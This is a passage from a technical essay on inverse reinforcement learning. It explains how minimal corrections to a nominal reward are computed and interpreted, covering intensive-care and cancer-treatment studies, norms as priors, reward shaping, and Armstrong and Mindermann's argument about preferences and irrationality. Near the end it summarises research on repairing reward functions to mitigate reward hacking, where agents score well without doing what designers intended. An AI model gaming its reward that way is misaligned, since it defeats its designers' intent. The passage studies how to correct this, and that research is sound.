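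This result supports the model of how passengers respond to changed rewards. It doesn't test the cheapest plan for reaching a target, because the city built a subway line rather than offering the incentives the method would recommend.

### What doctors saw that the records left out

A change in reward can also represent missing information. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of doctors who use treatment A for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for everyone else. If a quarter of the patients have low blood pressure but the records omit blood pressure, an analyst might conclude that B is the better treatment and that the doctors made a mistake a quarter of the time. Benac and colleagues instead assume that the doctors chose well, and ask how much the reward would have to vary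 between patients to explain the doctors' choices.

A single corrected reward can't do this unless it makes the two treatments equally good. Similarly, if a quarter of the agents in the fork went right and the rest went left, a single reward for all of them would have to make left and right equally good. If each agent had its own reward, those going left would need no correction and those going right would each need one of L1 size 1, so the average size would be 0.25.

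Their method has two phases. The first trains a neural network to represent a single nominal reward r̄(x,a) for all episodes, where x is the recorded information and an episode is one complete record, such as a patient's hospital stay. Training makes the recorded actions as likely as possible under a probabilistic choice rule like that of Wu and colleagues, and penalises action values that violate the matching form of the Bellman equation. The nominal reward is therefore learned from the same behaviour that the correction is later used to explain.

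The second phase freezes the shared reward and adds a correction for each episode n:

r_n(x,a) = r̄(x,a) + Σ_k exp(−‖x − μ_k‖² / (2σ²)) × z_n(k,a).

Each term in the sum is a smooth bump, called a kernel, in the reward for action a. The bump has height z_n(k,a) at its centre μ_k and fades as x moves away, at a rate set by the width σ. All episodes share the same centres, but each has its own heights. Kernels are useful when the recorded information x is continuous, because the method doesn't need a separate correction for every possible value.

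The second phase trains the heights, the centres and the network that predicts action values. It penalises the L1 norm of each episode's heights, and a further penalty favours setting all the heights at unneeded centres to zero. Another term keeps the predictions for zero heights close to those of the first phase, so any improvement in fit should come from the corrections.

Benac and colleagues measure the size of the correction as the average L1 norm of the kernel heights. A height counts once per episode, however many decisions it affects. The size also depends on the width of the kernels, because a wider kernel affects more situations at the same height. It depends on how random the choice rule is too, so they hold that randomness fixed when they compare sizes. They train neural networks instead of solving a linear program, so they have no guarantee of finding the smallest possible correction.

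The researchers tested the method on three simulated navigation tasks, a simulator of brain cancer treatment and real intensive-care records. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of recorded actions that the model matches. For navigation, it counts only actions taken in places where hidden information affects the choice.

| Task and recorded information | Accuracy with shared reward | Accuracy with corrections | Average L1 size |
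|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one decision | 67.9 | 99.6 | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two linked decisions | 59.6 | 98.4 | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two independent decisions | 59.4 | 97.1 | 2.7 |
| Cancer, all but one feature | 93.7 | 97.7 | 0.54 |
| Cancer, time and two tissue measurements | 91.7 | 97.2 | 0.91 |
| Cancer, time only | 87.9 | 96.3 | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded features | 63.2 | 89.4 | 5.63 |
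| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2 | 90.7 | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8 | 90.2 | 13.66 |

In the navigation tasks, the records contain the agent's position but not the hidden facts that determine whether it should go left or right. Away from these decisions, the shared reward alone matched more than 99 per cent of actions. One hidden fact controls the single decision in the first task and both decisions in the second, while the third task has two separate hidden facts. Benac and colleagues note that the size of the correction depends on the number of hidden facts rather than the number of decisions.

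The formula for the correction doesn't fully explain this pattern, because the reward has to favour a direction in two separate places in both two-decision tasks, which suggests corrections of similar size. One possible reason for the difference is that a wide kernel can favour the same direction in both places, which helps only when the decisions are linked. Another is that the network that predicts action values also receives the heights as an input, so it could learn to predict the second decision from a height in the first, even without a change in reward at the second. Benac and colleagues warn that the size of the correction is meaningful only if violations of the Bellman equation stay small, since otherwise the network could copy behaviour in this way.

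The cancer simulator covers 30 monthly decisions about whether to give chemotherapy. As Benac and colleagues hid more features, the correction roughly tripled, from 0.54 to 1.65. Accuracy with corrections also fell slightly, so matching the same share of actions in every case would probably have required an even larger increase. When the records contained only the time, the largest corrections were near months 3, 9 and 22, where the shared reward had matched the treatments poorly.

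The intensive-care data cover 1,684 stays by patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Each hour, doctors could give a drug that raises blood pressure, intravenous fluid, both or neither. Adding features with little predictive value to a state that contained only the time barely changed the size of the correction, but including all 14 recorded clinical variables cut it by more than half. Benac and colleagues take this as evidence that the size of the correction reflects missing information relevant to the decision, not just the number of missing features.

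Even with all the recorded variables, a correction of 5.63 remained. Benac and colleagues suggest that doctors may have used bedside assessments or other unrecorded information about the patient. The navigation tasks were designed so that hidden facts caused the different choices. In intensive care, doctors may also have had different goals or made mistakes, which the method rules out by assuming that they chose well.

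The higher accuracy is weaker evidence than the change in size. The method fits each stay's heights to the same treatments it then has to match, so accuracy should improve even if the heights have no medical meaning. This also makes it hard to interpret Benac and colleagues' comparison with earlier results of 50 to 60 per cent on this task. Those results come from *Inverse Transition Learning* (2024), which also assumes that doctors are close to optimal but uses their decisions to estimate how patients' health changes rather than what the doctors value.

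## What a correction says about values

The conclusions about people in the studies of patients, passengers and doctors were all based on changes in rewards. How far a correction supports such conclusions depends on what "value" means. In the technical sense, the value of a state, v(s), is the expected discounted total of rewards from that state onwards, while a person's values in the ordinary sense are what that person cares about.

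### Values as predictions

Each Bellman residual is a prediction error in the technical sense. It is the gap between v(s), a prediction of the total reward from s onwards, and a second prediction, made by looking one step ahead with the nominal reward. The correction cancels every gap that the optimality conditions don't allow.

Under the L-infinity correction of the fork, for example, v is 4.5 at D and R, and 5.5 at L. Given these values, the nominal reward is 0.45 too high for going left and for each step in L, and 0.45 too low for going right and for each step in R. The correction removes all four errors.

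The program can compute a correction for anything that follows a policy. If a ball always rolls right at a fork in a track, the program returns the same correction as it would for an agent that chose to go right, even though the ball has no preferences.

### Four premises about the agent

To conclude that an agent cares less about L, or more about R, than the nominal reward implied, an analyst needs four more premises:

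- The agent acted optimally for its own ends.
- The agent planned with the transition probabilities and discount that the analyst uses.
- The nominal reward was a reasonable belief about the agent.
- The norm ranks rewards by how plausible they are.

People often act suboptimally because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who sees a learner's actions but not its rewards. It assumes that the learner's average loss per step, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero. In the daily choice, such a learner could take A for the first hundred days and then settle on B. An analyst who used only those hundred days would wrongly conclude that the learner prefers A to B.

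When the learner faces the same choice repeatedly, the observer can do almost as well as the learner by always guessing that the learner's latest action is best. But no method can guarantee recovering the sizes of the rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any method, the total error grows in proportion to the number of steps for some learner. The observer can recover the sizes if the learner settles into the kind of probabilistic choice that Wu and colleagues assumed for passengers.

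The premise about planning covers the discount as well as the transition probabilities. Errors in the transition probabilities can move a correction from one state to another. To see the effect of the discount, suppose the fork's nominal reward also includes a bonus of 2 for going right. With a discount of 0.9, going left is worth 9, so it is still better than going right. With a discount of 0.5, going left is worth only 1, so the agent goes right. An analyst who assumes 0.9 when the agent's discount is 0.5 finds a gap of 7 and reports an L1 correction of 7/9, or about 0.78, at L or R. But the agent's values match the nominal reward exactly, and it is only less patient than the analyst assumed.

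A correction is only as informative as the nominal reward, which Chan and colleagues treat as a prior belief. For example, a nominal reward of zero everywhere never needs correcting. In the liver study, the nominal reward is expected days of life, which is a medical outcome. A correction to it compares the patient with someone who maximises life expectancy and doesn't show that the patient's values ever changed.

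Even two observations may not show that an agent's values have changed. Suppose an agent went left last year and goes right this year. If it values L and R equally, it could do both without any change in values. An analyst who took last year's behaviour as proof of the nominal reward would still report a change of size 1.

### Norms as prior beliefs

A norm measures plausibility if it comes from a prior, a probability distribution over rewards that describes what the analyst believed before seeing the behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (Qiao and Beling, 2011) uses a Gaussian prior on rewards that depend only on the state. It assumes that the agent always acts optimally, so observing the agent's policy rules out every inadmissible reward and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The most probable remaining reward is the admissible one closest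 to the prior mean, with distances weighted by the prior's covariance. It can be found by solving a convex quadratic program.

The same reasoning applies when each state-action pair has its own reward. If the prior mean is r0 and the errors in r0 are independent with equal variance, the most probable reward is the one given by the L2 correction.

A Laplace prior leads to the L1 norm. Its density falls exponentially with the size of each error, so for independent errors the joint density is proportional to

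exp( −Σ_s,a |r'(s,a) − r0(s,a)| / b ),

where b is the average size of an error. The density is highest where the L1 norm is smallest. If b differs between pairs, the most probable correction minimises a weighted L1 norm with weights 1/b.

The two priors differ in how plausible they make one large error relative to several small ones. Under the Laplace prior, a single error of 1 has the same density as two errors of 0.5, which is why the fork has many smallest L1 corrections. Under a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 0.5, two errors of 0.5 have about 2.7 times the density of a single error of 1.

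The L-infinity norm corresponds to a uniform prior, under which every reward lies within t of its nominal value and all such tables are equally probable. In the fork, this prior rules out the observed behaviour if t is below 0.45. At 0.45 it allows exactly one admissible table, the one given by the L-infinity correction. The L-infinity correction therefore gives the narrowest uniform prior that allows the behaviour. If t is larger, many admissible tables are equally probable.

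An analyst can also treat t as unknown and look for the most probable combination of t and rewards. For the fork's four rewards, the density inside the allowed range is (1/2t)⁴. If all values of t are equally plausible beforehand, the most probable combination has the smallest possible t, which again gives the L-infinity correction.

### A lower bound on the disagreement

The most probable reward can be a poor estimate, because it lies at the edge of the admissible set. Suppose only r(R) is uncertain in the fork. The agent's behaviour then shows that r(R) is at least 1, and the minimal correction sets it to 1. But the expected value of r(R) given the behaviour is 2 under a Laplace prior with b = 1, and about 1.53 under a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1.

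The size of the minimal correction is better read as a lower bound on the distance between r0 and the agent's true reward. If the true reward makes the agent's behaviour optimal, it is admissible and can't be closer to r0 than the closest admissible reward. In the fork, this means that under any prior, the true rewards must differ from the nominal ones by at least 1 in total, and at least one reward must differ by at least 0.45.

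The minimal correction puts no upper bound on how far the agent's reward is from r0. An agent that values each step in R at 30 also goes right, and its reward is 30 times as far from r0 as the L1 minimum. If the agent had gone left, the correction would have been zero, but the agent could still have valued L at 1,000 or at 0.001. Benac and colleagues interpret their corrections just as cautiously, as the least information that must be missing if the doctors acted well. They don't claim to recover that information.

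The bound applies to distances between reward tables, and these distances can overstate differences in preferences. For example, doubling every nominal reward in the fork moves the table an L1 distance of 1 but leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged.

### Rewriting the nominal reward

Potential shaping, which adds γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) φ(s') − φ(s) to each reward for some function φ of the state, also changes a reward table without changing which policies are optimal. Two analysts who start from differently shaped versions of the same nominal reward would therefore find the same smallest corrections.

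To see why, suppose that r' is admissible with value function v. After shaping, the residuals computed with v − φ are

r'(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) φ(s') − φ(s) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) { v(s') − φ(s') } − { v(s) − φ(s) }.

Every term in φ cancels, which leaves the original residuals, so the shaped reward is admissible too. Any correction that works for r0 therefore also works for the shaped r0, and subtracting the shaping proves the converse. The two analysts have the same set of valid corrections, so the smallest ones are the same under any norm, weighted or not.

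For example, setting φ(L) = 10 and φ to zero elsewhere changes r(L) from 1 to 0 and r(D,left) from 0 to 9. The agent now receives a single reward for going to L instead of a reward for each step there. One of the smallest L1 corrections still lowers r(L) by 1. In the original table, L then gives no reward. In the shaped table, going to L gives 9 and each step there gives −1. Shaping therefore changes the corrected reward but not the correction. The two corrected tables support the same choices, but an analyst might describe the first agent as indifferent to L and the second as disliking it.

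This result requires the analysts to use the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount. In the transplant example, replacing a lump sum with daily rewards changed the correction because it also changed which rewards the table contained. The result can also fail if an analyst limits the corrected rewards, for instance to values between 0 and 1, since shaping can move a reward outside that range.

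### Splitting a state

The L1 correction can change when an analyst describes the same situation in more detail. Suppose the analyst records whether the agent has spent an odd or even number of days in L, counting the day of arrival as the first. This splits L into two states that alternate, each with a nominal reward of 1, but changes nothing for the agent.

A policy that goes left now makes 0.9/0.19, or about 4.74, discounted visits to the odd state and 4.26 to the even state. The visit difference at R is still 9, which is now the largest of any state, so the unique smallest L1 correction is to raise r(R) by 1. Making L worthless would require lowering two rewards by 1 each, a total change of 2. Before the split, raising R and lowering L were equally small corrections, but an analyst who prefers the smaller change would now conclude that the agent has come to like R.

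Splitting R instead has the opposite effect, and the unique smallest correction lowers r(L) by 1. If the analyst splits both states, the L1 size of the smallest correction rises to 9/4.74 = 1.9, and only the rewards on odd days change. One of the smallest corrections then sets the reward in L to −0.9 on odd days and leaves it at 1 on even days. Few people would accept that as a description of what someone cares about.

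The L-infinity size stays at 0.45 in all of these cases because the formula sums the absolute visit differences, and 4.74 + 4.26 equals the original 9. This holds as long as the visit differences of the two parts have the same sign.

The Laplace prior explains the shift. Splitting L turns one uncertain reward into two independent ones, so making L worthless now takes two separate errors in the nominal reward. That would make sense if odd and even days could differ in unrelated ways. If they can't, the analyst should require both states to have the same reward and count any change to it once, which restores the original problem.

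### Predicting a new choice

If a correction describes what an agent cares about, it should predict choices the analyst has not yet seen. Suppose R closes, and a new action at D leads to another absorbing state with a reward of 0.3 per step. The new action is worth 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 at D, and the agent must choose between it and going left.

| Correction | Reward per step in L | Worth of going left | Predicted choice |
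|---|---|---|---|
| L1, lower r(L) by 1 | 0 | 0 | New option |
| L1, raise r(R) by 1 | 1 | 9 | Left |
| L2 | 0.51 | 4.5 | Left |
| L-infinity | 0.55 | 4.5 | Left |

The first two corrections have the same L1 size and explain the original behaviour equally well, but they predict opposite choices. A smallest L1 correction gives L and R a common reward x between 0 and 1, and it predicts the new option if x is below 0.3. The L2 and L-infinity corrections both predict "left" because they spread the change over L and R, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the agent still values L.

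The agent's actual choice would narrow the range of x. If the agent goes left, x is at least 0.3, and the analyst can then offer an option worth 0.65 per step. The analyst can locate x to within 0.01 in seven choices by always offering the midpoint of the remaining range.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) prove a general version of this result in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They study a person who faces many tasks and, in each one, maximises the sum of a known task reward and a fixed personal reward. The personal reward depends on the state, and an observer wants to learn it. A single task can't identify it, but an observer who chooses the tasks can run a separate search like the one above in every state at once. The number of tasks needed to learn the personal reward in every state to within ε grows only with log(1/ε), however many states there are.

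The search measures each state's reward relative to a reference state, whose reward is set to zero. The known task rewards fix the unit, so the scale of the personal reward is no longer ambiguous. If someone else chooses the tasks, they may all be uninformative. For example, if the same task repeats, the observer learns nothing more, though copying the person's behaviour is then good enough.

Transfer results for inverse reinforcement learning often depend on randomness in the agent's choices. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert whose behaviour follows a reward close to the intended one. The reward learned from this expert transfers to new dynamics about as well as the expert does, apart from estimation error. The paper excludes deterministic experts, who always take the same action in a given state, because its method relies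 on randomness to identify the reward. Minimal correction starts from a deterministic policy, so these guarantees don't apply to it.

Adding a new path to an existing state can also reveal a difference between shaped versions of the nominal reward. In the version where going left gives a one-time reward of 9 and L gives none, a second path from D to L would appear worthless unless the analyst added the same one-time reward to it.

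### Mistakes, false beliefs and missing information

An agent that goes right in the fork might still have the values given by the nominal reward. It could have pressed the wrong button, it could believe that the right-hand path leads to L, or it could know that L is closed today, which the analyst's model omits. The program returns the same correction in all three cases, but anyone who wanted to help the agent would need to know which explanation is true.

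A prior lets an analyst compare these explanations. Suppose only r(R) is uncertain, with a Laplace prior whose average error is 0.2. The probability that r(R) is at least 1 is then e⁻⁵/2, or about 0.34 per cent. If agents press the wrong button 1 per cent of the time, a slip is about three times as likely as a reward so far from the nominal one.

If the agent goes right again, and slips are independent, the probability of two slips is only 0.01 per cent, so the different reward is now about 34 times as likely. Repetition is evidence against random slips but not against a systematic error such as a false belief, because an agent that has mixed up the two paths will go right every time until it learns otherwise. If 1 per cent of agents have this false belief, it remains about three times as likely as the different reward, however many times the analyst sees the agent go right.

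Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, tested whether extra rewards could stand in for a bias. They simulated drivers on a small grid with parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice. The reward was 100 for reaching the goal and −100 for hitting a parked car. A car on ice had a 40 per cent chance of slipping sideways. Each driver noticed only some of the objects at the start of a trip and planned as if the others did not exist.

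In the comparison, the driver tended to overlook ice. An inverse reinforcement learning method started with the true reward and could add bonuses for driving on ice and for driving on ice between cones, as well as adjust the discount and the randomness of the choices. The best fit was noisier than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The original driver used two ice patches about equally often, while the fitted one used the first and mostly avoided the second.

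This is consistent with the result that every policy is optimal under some reward, because the method could change only a few quantities, not a separate reward for each state-action pair. The example shows that a small, interpretable change in reward may fail to reproduce a bias. In separate tests, Banerjee and colleagues fixed the reward and estimated the biases, which worked well for ice and cones but less well for parked cars. All the drivers were simulated. The researchers leave estimating rewards and biases together to future work.

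### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that no amount of behaviour can separate preferences from irrationality. They describe an agent as a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases, but an observer sees only the resulting policy.

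They prove in their first theorem that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy is enough to prove this. Observing behaviour therefore rules out no reward unless the observer assumes something about the planner.

If the planner were free to vary, the smallest correction would always be zero, because some planner explains the behaviour with the nominal reward unchanged. In the fork, one such planner picks the worst available action, which under the nominal reward is the action "right". The assumption of optimality, not closeness to r0, forces the reward to change.

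People often deal with this kind of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They give three explanations that fit any policy, shown here for the fork:

- The planner always goes right, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and going right has a reward of 1.
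- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and going right has a reward of −1.

Each of these three explanations takes only a short program to build once the policy is known. Any other explanation must also contain enough information to produce the policy, so it can't be much shorter. A second result is that if a planner and a reward explain the behaviour, so do the reversed planner and the negative of that reward. The reversal adds very little to the program, so simplicity barely distinguishes what a person wants from its opposite.

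The authors also argue that an explanation most people would accept is much more complex than these. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An acceptable explanation would have to specify how strong this bias is for chocolate, wine and everything else. They present this claim as a conjecture with qualitative support.

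### Replies to the argument

The conjecture is the easiest part to challenge. It requires a realistic account of people's preferences and biases to be more complex than the shortest program that produces their behaviour. Showing that the account is complex isn't enough, because human behaviour is complex too. If people act by combining goals with a biased planning process, the shortest program might describe that process.

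Another reply is an analogy with physics. Physicists separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions, although a "law" that simply listed every event would fit the data too. If simplicity can justify that separation, perhaps it can also justify separating preferences from the rest of a person's behaviour. The analogy is imperfect because a physicist mainly needs to predict events, and many separations could give the same predictions. Someone who wants to act on a person's behalf has to know which parts of the behaviour are preferences, even if they can already predict all of it.

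The result about opposites is harder to dismiss, but its force depends on what "barely" means. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability. If reversing both parts added ten bits, the reversed explanation would be about 1,000 times less probable. But the number of bits depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable to use.

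They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation alone can't supply. Minimal correction makes a very strong one by treating the agent as perfectly rational. It also adds a belief about the reward through r0 and the norm.

Stuart Armstrong (2020) explains in a later post, *Learning human preferences*, that the result doesn't mean preferences are unknowable. In an optimistic scenario, people label a few examples of biases and preferences, and an algorithm generalises from them and can then learn from psychology papers, fiction and other human writing. In a pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate. For example, Armstrong argues that the anchoring bias in the social security experiment is formally very similar to a matter of taste.

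### Evidence beyond behaviour

One remedy is to use tasks with known rewards to learn how a person makes decisions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a model on such tasks to infer rewards directly from behaviour. In the fork, an analyst could pay the agent known amounts for L and R and see how often it chose the smaller payment. This approach still requires an assumption about the planner, namely that the agent makes similar mistakes when the rewards are unknown.

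*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers an agent's preferences together with other properties, such as how it plans. In one experiment, 50 people watched a character who went to a doughnut shop more often than to a vegetarian café. About 54 per cent judged that the character preferred the café, and the model gave this a probability of 59 per cent. The result shows that many people don't assume that a person prefers what they choose most often. But the margin of error was 7 points, so the judgements were also consistent with an even split. The model's agreement with the participants doesn't prove that the participants were right about the character.

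People can also be asked what they prefer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that learns a correction to add to a designer's reward. People choose between behaviour that maximises the current reward and behaviour from a reference policy, and the method uses their choices to update the correction. The ambiguity is the same as in the fork, because either raising the reward of the preferred behaviour or lowering the reward of the other would explain a choice.

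One approach favours lowering the reward for the unwanted behaviour over raising the reward for the preferred one. Most known cases of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what the designer intended, come from rewards that are too generous to some unwanted behaviour. The approach's training objective therefore penalises corrections to the reward for the preferred behaviour, and corrections to either reward where the original already ranked the two behaviours correctly. In the fork, it would favour lowering r(L) over raising r(R), and so would predict the new option. The justification is how designers tend to go wrong, information that neither the L1 nor the L-infinity norm contains.

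They tested the method on pandemic policy, insulin dosing, traffic control and a small gardening task. It matched or outperformed every alternative in all four, with the same number of comparisons or fewer. Removing the two penalties made the results less stable and lowered performance. The method also did best in the insulin task, where the original reward penalized good treatment too heavily because of its cost, so the method's success doesn't depend entirely on the designer having set rewards too high.

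In these experiments, a computer generated the answers from the true reward, with some randomness, so the researchers could check whether the repaired reward led to good behaviour, but not whether real people's answers would reflect what they care about. A comment on Armstrong's post suggests comparing what people approve of with what they do, since many biases affect the two differently. For instance, people often give less weight to the future when they act than when they state their preferences. An analyst would still have to decide which better represents the person's values.
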